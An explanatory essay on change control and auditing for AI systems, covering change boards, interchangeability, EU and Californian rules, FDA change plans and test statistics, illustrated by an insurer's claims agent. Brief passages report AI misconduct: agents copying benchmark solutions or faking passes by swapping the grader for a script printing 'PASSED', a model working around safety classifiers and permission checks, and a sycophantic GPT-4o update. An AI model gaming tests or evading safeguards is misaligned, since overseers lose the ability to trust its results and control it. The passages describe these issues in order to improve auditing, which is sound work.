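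The strongest argument for change boards is still the one from Minuteman, that a board that sees the whole system can catch effects a single team would miss. The Claude Code bug supports this argument, although the wider view in that case came from a better tool rather than a board meeting. When Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code with access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

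Some evidence from industry favours careful governance. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Firms had proportionally fewer incidents from changes if they had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year, or if they drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to work out a change's effects. Neither finding shows that change boards were responsible for the lower incident rates.

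### The evidence against boards

The best-known evidence against change boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys people who build and run software about their practices and results. In DORA's annual report, Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) drew on six years of work and data from more than 31,000 professionals. They used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar cases, to sort respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers.

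DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) compared formal approval by an outside board or senior manager with a lightweight process that everyone understood. Respondents whose organisations required formal approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The report found no evidence that formal approval reduced the share of changes that failed. Respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

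DORA's explanation is that approvals slow releases, so teams save up changes and release them in larger batches. Larger batches are more likely to cause problems, and it is harder to tell which change caused them. The survey data supported the link between additional approvals, slower releases and larger batches. DORA therefore recommends that a colleague review each change during development and that automated tests catch errors early.

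The research group's earlier book, also called *Accelerate* (2018), criticized outside approval more strongly. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, it reports that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the failure rate. It calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

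These findings are correlations in what people reported about their own organisations, and the cause may run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so poor performance may lead to boards. The performance measure also includes how quickly and how often a team releases software, and any approval step will slow both. The failure rate matters more for safety, and on that measure the findings give no evidence that boards help or harm. A failure rate can also hide differences in severity, since a board that prevented one disastrous change a year would barely affect it.

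The FCA's figures come from records of actual changes, which makes them a useful check on the surveys. Change advisory boards, as they are usually called in commercial IT, approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes and 1.5 per cent for emergency changes, which skip or shorten some of the checks.

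These numbers are weaker evidence against boards than they seem. Firms send their most complex changes to the board, so a higher failure rate is expected. A high approval rate could mean that the board approves changes without scrutiny, or that people fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. The emergency figure may be too low, because a firm with an incident already open may not log a new one. The FCA still questioned how effective the boards were as a check. It also found, as DORA had, that firms making smaller and more frequent releases had better results.

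Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which reports on the analyst firm's own survey, found that effective change management correlated strongly with service availability. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or the failure rate.

DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals about the effect of AI coding tools on software teams for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. RedMonk (2025) reports that greater use of AI was now associated with higher throughput, but still with less stable delivery. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a growing volume of changes in organisations without strong automated tests, version control and fast feedback. The survey did not test change boards, but its findings suggest that a board which struggles to review every change today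 will find it harder as AI writes more of them.

### Approval in proportion to risk

Defenders of boards can reply that boards should review only risky changes. This is already defence practice, where minor changes don't normally go to the government's board. NASA advises setting levels of control according to how critical a change is and how far its effects reach. For small projects, it allows a one-person board, with at least one other reviewer for high-risk changes.

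DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake and recommends identifying high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. DORA would keep change boards for coordinating teams, improving the process and making business decisions that need senior approval, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch. Lowering the reasoning effort in Claude Code was roughly this kind of decision.

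Whether outsiders improve decisions about individual high-risk changes remains in dispute. DORA's own results differ slightly. *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the 2018 book, reports that requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not significantly correlated with performance. The 2019 report found a negative effect from formal approval of "significant changes", which would seem to include many of the same cases. Neither study covered systems whose behaviour can change because of one sentence in a prompt.

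That sensitivity makes it hard to sort AI changes by risk. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, and Anthropic had weeks of reassuring test results for its word limits. The defence criteria don't solve the problem, because the insurer's product baseline lists the prompt version. Under a literal reading, every prompt edit would affect a baseline and count as major, so the board would have to review even punctuation corrections.

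A more practical rule would consider what the agent could do if the change went wrong, and whether anyone could undo it. The number of edited lines matters much less. The insurer could use a scheme like this:

| Change | Who approves it | How it enters service |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter wait before repeating a failed policy lookup | Another engineer, after automated tests | On all servers at once |
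| New wording in the system prompt | Another engineer and the claims manager, after tests on past claims | On one server first, with people checking its payments |
| New model snapshot, new tool or higher payment limit | A board that includes someone from outside the claims and software teams | In stages, with people approving every payment at first |
| Return to an earlier approved version | The engineer on duty, with a review the next day | Immediately |

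The last row is the emergency rule. Returning to an approved version is usually safer than a hurried repair, so the engineer on duty should be able to do it without waiting for a meeting. The engineer should also be able to switch off automatic payments altogether. A newly written emergency prompt is riskier, so a second person should approve it, even at night. A new model snapshot should go to the board, partly because it may amount to a new system.

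### Testing the third premise

The insurer can nearly guarantee that nobody makes an unapproved change to the parts it hosts. It would give write access to the live system only to its deployment tool, which would refuse any change without a recorded approval from someone other than the author. DORA points out that a team can meet this approval requirement with an ordinary version control system that authenticates and logs each approval. A few administrators will still need emergency access, and the tool should record every use and alert someone who doesn't have that access.

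A written policy isn't enough to prevent unreviewed changes. xAI had a review process for prompts, but at least one person could change the live prompt without going through it.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents pose a different problem. By the companies' own accounts, each change went through the normal process, so the premise appears to have held even though the products got worse. An investigator could have traced the bad behaviour to an approved configuration, which is all that traceability requires, but the companies needed better tests to prevent it.

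A change board can't review changes to parts that other companies run if those companies don't disclose them. The FCA found that most of the firms it reviewed did not track changes by their suppliers, and that suppliers often did not tell customers about them. Changes caused 22 per cent of the supplier incidents that firms reported in 2019. The insurer's board could approve a model snapshot, but the provider could still alter the inference stack that runs it. The supplier of the damage estimator could replace its entire model without sending the insurer a proposal to review.

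## When a changed system counts as a new one

If the supplier of the damage estimator retrains its model, the insurer has to decide whether its earlier tests and approval still apply or whether it now has a different part. Defence engineers answer such questions by asking whether the new part is interchangeable with the old one. Lawmakers have written their own criteria for AI, and the results often differ.

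### Interchangeability and part numbers

According to the Department of Defense, a part gets a new part number whenever a change makes the old and new versions no longer interchangeable. Two items are interchangeable if they perform equivalently and one can replace the other with no changes, other than adjustment, to either item or the parts around them. A modified unit keeps its serial number, so its history stays attached to it even if its part number changes.

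Engineers usually judge interchangeability by form, fit and function. Form means shape, size, weight and other physical parameters or, for software, the programming language and storage medium. Fit is the ability to connect to another item or become part of it, and function is what the item is designed to do. A bracket from a new mould keeps its part number if it stays within the tolerances on the drawing. It needs a new part number if its bolt holes are too far apart for the old bolts.

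Some items are interchangeable in only one direction. Under a military naming rule reproduced by Integrated Publishing, a modified item keeps its type name, with an added letter, if it is at least one-way interchangeable with the original and all previous models. An item that is merely similar gets a new name. Backward compatibility is a comparable idea in software. A new payment tool that accepts every request the old one accepted, plus some others, can replace the old tool, but the old tool can't always replace it.

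### Major and minor changes

Change classes depend on more than interchangeability. Under the Department of Defense's criteria, a change to documents that the government controls is major (Class I) if it does any of the following:

- It affects a requirement in the functional or allocated baseline.
- It affects any approved baseline, and also cost, warranties or contract milestones.
- It affects the product baseline, and also safety, compatibility, interchangeability, training, the approved sources of a part or another matter on a set list.

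Any other change to these documents is minor (Class II). The US Air Force process guide *Change Control* replaced the class numbers with "major" and "minor" in November 2019.

A change can therefore be major even if the old and new parts are interchangeable. Suppose a new release of the claims agent made the same decisions as before, but staff had to learn a different way of reviewing doubtful claims. The need for training would make the change major.

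Under these criteria, a change can affect the product baseline and still be minor. Correcting a comma in the insurer's prompt, for example, is minor unless it also affects safety or something else on the list. With a language model, it is hard to be sure without testing that the correction has no such effect.

### Form, fit and function in an AI system

The defence definitions need some interpretation before they can apply to AI. The table gives one possible reading.

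| Part | Form | Fit | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Architecture, number format and file format | Works with the tokeniser, template, serving software and tool-call format | Gives acceptable answers on the operator's task |
| Prompt | Wording, language and length | Leaves enough room for the rest of the input; names tools that exist | Produces the required behaviour from a particular model |
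| Tool schema | Field names, data types and description | Matches the code that carries out the call | Leads the model to call the tool at the right time with the right inputs |

Of form, fit and function, form is the least informative for weights. Quantising a model changes its form, but the effect on its answers can be large or negligible. Some failures are problems of fit that a digest would not detect, such as Kimi K2's broken tool calling on vLLM.

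Function is the hardest to judge, partly because a prompt does nothing without a model. Two prompts may work interchangeably with one model snapshot and produce different decisions with the next. The Department of Defense requires engineers to consider every use of an item when they classify a change. If the insurer's motor-claims agent used the same text about exclusions, an edit that was harmless for home insurance could be a major change for motor.

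A one-line prompt edit can be a major change. Suppose the prompt tells the agent to pass a claim to staff if the cause of the damage is unclear, and someone adds "unless it is under £500". The edit barely changes the form and does not affect the fit, but the agent now pays some doubtful claims by itself. The functional baseline requires a person to handle those claims, so the edit meets the first criterion for a major change.

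The effect of that edit is obvious from its text, but the harm from Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code was much less obvious. Engineers therefore can't reliably classify prompt edits just by reading them.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar test for high-risk systems, described in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a research centre on European regulation. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

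The EU AI Act (European Union, 2024) treats a substantially modified system as new, so the system needs another conformity assessment. If a different company makes the modification, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A recital to the Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

There is an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to their performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

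The initial assessment is thus the baseline, and much depends on how the provider writes it. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to choose staff for promotion, gives it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification.

Other changes to the same system are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain it on the latest year of applications, or adjust the scoring through the vendor's settings. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects who has to reassess the system later and how often. A broad assessment would save work after each change, but the provider would need evidence for everything it covered.

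CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that could affect compliance. Its own list includes new tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, but in June 2026 it was still preparing them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products under EU safety law and AI safety components in them. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage a provider from improving an old system, because a significant improvement would bring it under the full rules.

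### Modified models in EU and Californian law

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the insurer rents, have applied since August 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new model only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties are then limited to the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fallback threshold, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose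 models.

An ordinary fine-tune is far below either figure. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the insurer's model had 100 billion parameters and the insurer trained all of them on 10 million tokens from past claims, the total would be:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The lower fallback threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is more than 5,000 times as high. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

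The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes that the computation threshold is only indicative, and that some modifications alter behaviour and risk substantially with little computation. Whether a change creates a new model also depends on who makes it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, never does. A provider could therefore retrain a model until customers could no longer use the old and new versions interchangeably, and EU law would still treat them as the same model.

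*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". If a model covered by the law received an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, its developer would have to decide for itself whether to publish a report.

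### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer plan for frequent updates by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new marketing application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

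The process works as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it plans to make. They must keep the device within its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and installing each change. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the update procedure.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
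4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and, if satisfied, authorises both.
5. The manufacturer later develops a change and tests it according to the protocol. If the change passes, the manufacturer can release it and document it without a new application. If the change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.

A change outside the plan goes through the normal regulatory process and may need a new application. For example, a plan might allow the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans to retrain it for another brand of scanner, provided it misses no more strokes than before, but not to start selling it for detecting tumours.

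The insurer could write a similar plan for its system prompt. Its board might approve in advance any edit that only clarifies how the agent should apply existing exclusions. Each edit would have to pass a test on 1,000 past claims. The agent could decide no more than 10 of them differently from the approved version, and it could not pay any excluded claim that it had previously refused. The claims manager and an engineer could then release the edit without another board meeting. An edit that let the agent pay doubtful claims would be outside the plan even if it passed the test.

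A plan for one part may not protect the rest of the system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second system uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide when to alert ward staff. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were validated with the old scores, so their performance may get worse even though nobody has changed them. The same could happen to the claims agent if the supplier of the damage estimator improved its model.

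### Four changes to the claims agent

The tests can be compared by applying them to four possible changes:

- The insurer fine-tunes the model on past claims.
- Someone adds the line that lets the agent pay doubtful claims under £500.
- The insurer replaces the damage estimator with a rival service that returns its reports in the same format.
- The software team moves the scaffolding to a new operating system, with no intended change in behaviour.

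The only insurance uses on the AI Act's high-risk list involve life and health insurance, so an agent that handles home insurance claims would probably not be high-risk. The table assumes that it is, to show how the test would work.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | Prompt edit | New damage estimator | Scaffolding upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New identity under the interchangeability test | Yes, if decisions differ by more than the tolerance | Yes | No, if its reports match the old ones closely enough | No, if the tests show no significant difference |
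| Defence change class | Major, if the models are not interchangeable | Major | Major, if the baseline names the approved supplier | Minor, if nothing on the list is affected |
| EU substantial modification | Yes, if it is unplanned and affects compliance | Probably, because it reduces human oversight | Yes, if it is unplanned and affects compliance, for example through lower accuracy | Possibly, since a recital mentions operating systems |
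| New model under the Commission's compute threshold | No | No | No | No |
| Report under SB 53 | No; the insurer is not a frontier developer | No | No | No |
| Release under a plan like the FDA's | Yes, if the plan covers retraining and the model passes | No, because it changes what the agent may decide | Only if the plan covers a change of supplier | Yes, if the plan covers it and the tests pass |

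The classifications differ most for the prompt edit. It is a major change in defence practice and probably a substantial modification under EU law, but it doesn't count towards the compute threshold because it involves no training. Replacing the damage estimator could count as a major change even if the new one is interchangeable with the old one, because the insurer would depend on a different supplier. An engineer could consider the scaffolding upgrade minor, but it could still require a new conformity assessment in the EU.

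Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because the tests have different purposes. A technician uses a part number to check whether a spare will work, while the compute threshold determines which company has legal duties for a model. But an operator can't safely substitute one test for another. For example, the fact that a fine-tune doesn't create a new model under EU law is no reason to skip testing it.

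### Whether changed behaviour can count as the same

Most of these tests assume that people can tell a significant change in behaviour from an insignificant one. A sceptic could object that a language model's behaviour has no boundary between the two. The model can receive an unlimited variety of inputs, and Blagojevich and Sunderland found that some decisions can change when an operator restarts a server. If sameness required identical decisions, their restart would have created a new system, but any looser standard might seem arbitrary.

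Manufactured parts have the same problem, since no two bolts are exactly alike. Engineers solve it by stating a tolerance in the approved documents. The Department of Defense's definition of functional characteristics includes tolerances. The exact limit is partly a judgement, but once someone with authority has set it, others can check whether a part meets it.

An AI operator can do the same. Let *D*(*a*, *b*) be the share of a fixed set of test cases on which versions *a* and *b* make different decisions. The operator treats *b* as interchangeable with *a* if:

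*D*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *t*

The tolerance *t* has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same version. In the restart example, about 0.8 per cent of decisions changed, so an unaltered system would have failed at a tolerance of 0.5 per cent.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the tolerance is 1 per cent, and versions 15, 16 and 17 of the prompt each differ from the version before on 0.8 per cent of the test claims. Every edit passes, but version 17 could differ from version 14 on as much as 2.4 per cent. The insurer can prevent this drift by comparing each new version with the one its board originally approved. The military naming rule similarly requires a modified item to be interchangeable with the original and all previous models.

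A single percentage doesn't distinguish harmless changes from serious ones. Ten changed decisions might mean that staff review ten more claims, or that the insurer makes ten wrong payments of £8,400. The insurer therefore needs separate limits for different kinds of error, with the strictest for errors it can't easily reverse. A functional configuration audit would then check whether the agent stays within those limits.

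Even with good limits, the tests cover only a sample of possible claims, so two versions that pass as interchangeable may still treat an unusual claim differently. This weakens the reply to the sceptic, but the reply still holds because the operator needs to know whether an earlier approval still applies and doesn't have to prove the versions identical to find out.

A declared tolerance also helps with parts that have no version numbers. The insurer could send the damage estimator the same photographs every week and compare the reports with those it received when it approved the service. If the difference exceeded the tolerance, the insurer would treat the estimator as a new part and review it again, even if the supplier had not announced a change.

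## Functional configuration audit of AI systems

A tolerance is useful only if someone checks that the system stays within it. In configuration management, that check is the functional configuration audit. The fourth premise is that audits can confirm that a system matches both its records and its specification, and the functional audit covers the specification.

### The procedure in defence and at NASA

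The Department of Defense distinguishes verification from audit. Engineers verify an item throughout development by testing and inspecting it, and auditors later examine the records of that work. If the item passes a functional audit, they certify that it meets its performance specification. The audit runs roughly as follows:

1. The organisers choose a team of experts and gather the specification, test procedures and results. One form in use, the *Functional Configuration Audit Checklist*, includes a check that someone has reviewed and approved the test procedures.
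2. The auditors compare the requirements with the evidence. NASA suggests that they check the formal test documents against the test data, review every approved change, confirm that all the testing took place and rerun some tests if appropriate. They examine a sample of the records, not all of them.
3. They list the discrepancies. NASA grades each one as major or minor by its range and effect.
4. The developer corrects the causes, and the auditors follow up. The Department of Defense does not consider the requirements met until the developer has closed every action item.
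5. The auditors complete the certifications, which go into the Department of Defense's audit report.

Software auditors may have more latitude at the end of an audit. According to AcqNotes' *Software Functional Configuration Audit*, they can find a program fit for its intended use despite open discrepancies, as long as the discrepancies don't prevent safe use.

NASA wants auditors to have no direct responsibility for the product they audit. Its handbook cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999 after one team's software supplied thrust data in imperial units and another team's software was written for metric. The investigators recommended auditing all data that passed between NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the contractor to check that it complied with the specification.

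According to the Department of Defense, each item needs a full functional audit only once. After a major change, engineers do only the checks that the change proposal specifies. The checks range from a short analysis of how similar the new design is to the old one to a test programme as long as the original.

### Specifications, evaluations and system cards

AI developers have rough counterparts to most parts of this procedure. The closest counterpart to an audit report is a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and their results.

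| Part of the audit | Model provider | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Usage policies and statements of intended behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution | Functional baseline of the claims agent |
| Test evidence | Evaluation suites and expert testing | Decisions on past claims, graded by claims staff |
| Discrepancies | Failures and limitations described in the system card | Wrong decisions, each with an owner and a deadline |
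| Certification | Decision to release the model | Signature of someone outside the claims and software teams |

Some evaluations test whether a model conforms to a written rule. The main safety metric in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 measures how often the model avoids output that the company's policies disallow. Other evaluations only measure ability, and no specification states what score the model should get.

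System cards are less independent than NASA would like. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations itself, although outside testers also contributed. The provider has also never tested its model on the insurer's claims, so a system card can't certify the claims agent and the insurer needs its own audit.

NASA's advice to compare test documents with test data is particularly important for AI, because a good score can come from a faulty test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark that gives coding agents real software problems. When agents had internet access, one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them once the researchers blocked the site. The original grading program also ran on the machine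 the agent had just used, so an agent could get full marks without solving anything by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI investigated one of GPT-5.5's scores and found that it came from requests to translate disallowed text. OpenAI's policies permit such translations.

### Incomplete specifications

Nobody can specify what a language model should do with every possible input. An audit against an incomplete specification may therefore certify a system that behaves badly, just as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's automated tests.

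Even narrow tasks are difficult to specify. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, with 23 engineers who worked for 404 hours. In 141 of these tasks, the main defect was that the tests required something missing from the instructions. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample".

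Defence practice allows for the specification being incomplete. If an item falls short of the approved specification, the Department of Defense expects the contractor to correct it under the existing contract. If the item meets its specification but not its users' needs, the usual remedy is to change the requirements. The sycophancy in GPT-4o was a problem of this second kind.

Engineers can also look for gaps before release. Dan and colleagues gave each corrected instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and accepted the correction only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. The insurer could give its written rules to a claims handler who had not seen the agent's test cases, and ask for decisions on 100 past claims. Where the handler disagreed with the expected answers, the rules might be ambiguous or incomplete.

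This reply is more convincing about the insurer than about its model provider. The claims agent has one job, and most of its rules already exist in policy wordings. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer will probably keep discovering requirements after release.

### How many tests are enough

A further objection is that test evidence for AI is statistical. The agent's answers vary, so passing a test once does not prove that it meets the requirement. But hardware inspectors also rely on samples, and an auditor of an AI system can likewise state how much error the evidence leaves possible.

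Suppose the agent fails each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For example, 1,000 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, but not that it is zero. An audit of the claims agent might produce the following results:

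| Requirement | Limit | Test result | Conclusion at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay valid claims up to £10,000 | At least 95% paid | 968 of 1,000 paid | Met; the true rate is at least 95.7% |
| Refuse excluded claims | At most 0.5% paid | 0 of 400 paid | Undecided; the true rate could be as high as 0.75% |
| Pass doubtful claims to staff | At least 98% passed on | 470 of 500 passed on | Not met |

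The agent made no mistakes on the excluded claims, but the auditors could not certify that requirement because they would need 600 such claims without a failure.

Most test suites are too small to detect very rare failures. In Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from monitoring after release.

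The trials must also resemble the work the system will do. OpenAI cautioned in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". For the insurer, 1,000 trials involving burst pipes would be poor evidence of how the system handles slow leaks.

### Detecting a small decline

After a change, engineers usually want to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. This can take far more tests than people expect. Suppose a success rate falls from 70 to 67 per cent, and the engineers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If they test each version on a separate set of tasks, each set needs this many:

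*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The products in the middle measure how much each version's results vary from task to task. Because the size of the fall is squared, detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many tasks.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number, because tasks that both pass or both fail cancel out. If *d* is the share of tasks that only one version passes and δ is the fall in the success rate, the number of tasks in this paired test is approximately:

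*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran coding agents with the same model, scaffolding and tasks to measure how often outcomes changed. On a set of 45 hard tasks, the median was 13 per cent. On a larger and easier set, 6 to 8 per cent of outcomes changed for one of the models. The table applies these rates to the fall from 70 to 67 per cent.

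| Test design | Share of tasks with different outcomes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | Not applicable | 3,760 for each version |
| Same tasks | 13% | About 1,130 |
| Same tasks | 7% | About 600 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula, by which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions in a typical paired case. Repeating each question lets a test detect smaller differences. In another example, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier results, partly because this changes the model's behaviour. An auditor has the same objection, because the test would then use a different configuration from the one in service.

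All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If 200 of the insurer's test claims came from one storm, they might provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated claims. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the margin of error on DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

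A test may find no statistically significant decline because any decline is small or because the test had too few cases to detect a larger one. OpenAI reported that for GPT-5.5, "regressions are not statistically significant" in most categories of disallowed content, which could be true for either reason. An auditor should therefore set the largest acceptable decline in advance and certify the new version only if the confidence interval excludes any larger decline.

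### Tests on a different configuration

The version that a developer tests may also differ from the one it releases. For example, the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, contains two statements about the tested version that conflict if read literally. In the summary of its risk findings, Anthropic wrote that it had run all the evaluations in that section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explained that several scores on chemical and biological risks came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without safeguards.

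Anthropic had a good reason to use the other version. It wanted to know how much the model could help someone make a weapon, and the final model's refusals would have lowered the scores. Most of the experts who tested the model by hand also used the earlier snapshot, which Anthropic called representative. But the final model had more training and might have been more capable, so an auditor would want to see the comparison that supported this claim.

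Other developers have published results with similar gaps. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran every evaluation on a "near-final release checkpoint". xAI also added a fixed safety prompt and input filters when it offered the model through its API. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without its system-level safeguards to check whether the underlying model was safe enough. Neither company's results measure the full product, which may well be safer than they suggest.

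The labels on reported results can also be wrong. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, changing the model name on figures in three sections and the reasoning effort listed for one result.

The test software also needs a version number. Anthropic rewrote its software for a multiple-choice virology test to support newer models' settings. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but a reader who compared an old score with a new one could draw the wrong conclusion.

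Careful procedure can fix most of this. A developer can record the digest of the exact configuration it tested, then repeat the important tests on the release version. The defence handbook also requires a check that any part redesigned after the functional audit still meets the specification. The insurer has one advantage over its provider. It tests the model through the same API it uses for customers' claims, so its tests automatically include the provider's current safeguards.

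### How much scaffolding changes a score

A difference between the tested and released configurations matters only if it affects results. The same weights have sometimes produced very different scores with different scaffolding. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on the original SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's score rose from 63 to 99 when the testers used a new adapter, the layer that connects the model to the test environment.

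*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. This figure excludes runs affected by a software defect; with those runs included, the gap was 14 points. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so scaffold design may not explain the whole difference.

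Some apparent effects of configuration changes are partly chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting moved a model's success rate by as much as 27 percentage points on a customer-service test. But the test had only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks, and rerunning another configuration unchanged gave a difference of two tasks.

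Liu and Han's reruns can separate the effect of a configuration change from run-to-run variation. They tested seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds. On the 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed a median of 13 per cent of outcomes, the same as rerunning with the same scaffold, while switching models changed 26 per cent. On the larger set of 445 tasks, they could show that eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were no larger than 5 points.

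There were exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the same two scaffolds on the hard tasks.

Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 642 tasks in their revised benchmark. The table gives the percentage that each model solved.

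| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Individual results can change even when total scores stay similar, as can happen with quantised copies of a model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

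There is less evidence on safety tests. Starace cites a large study of six models by Gringras, which found that scaffolding had little effect on safety scores when the question format stayed the same. The system prompt can matter more. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, safety instructions in the prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests.

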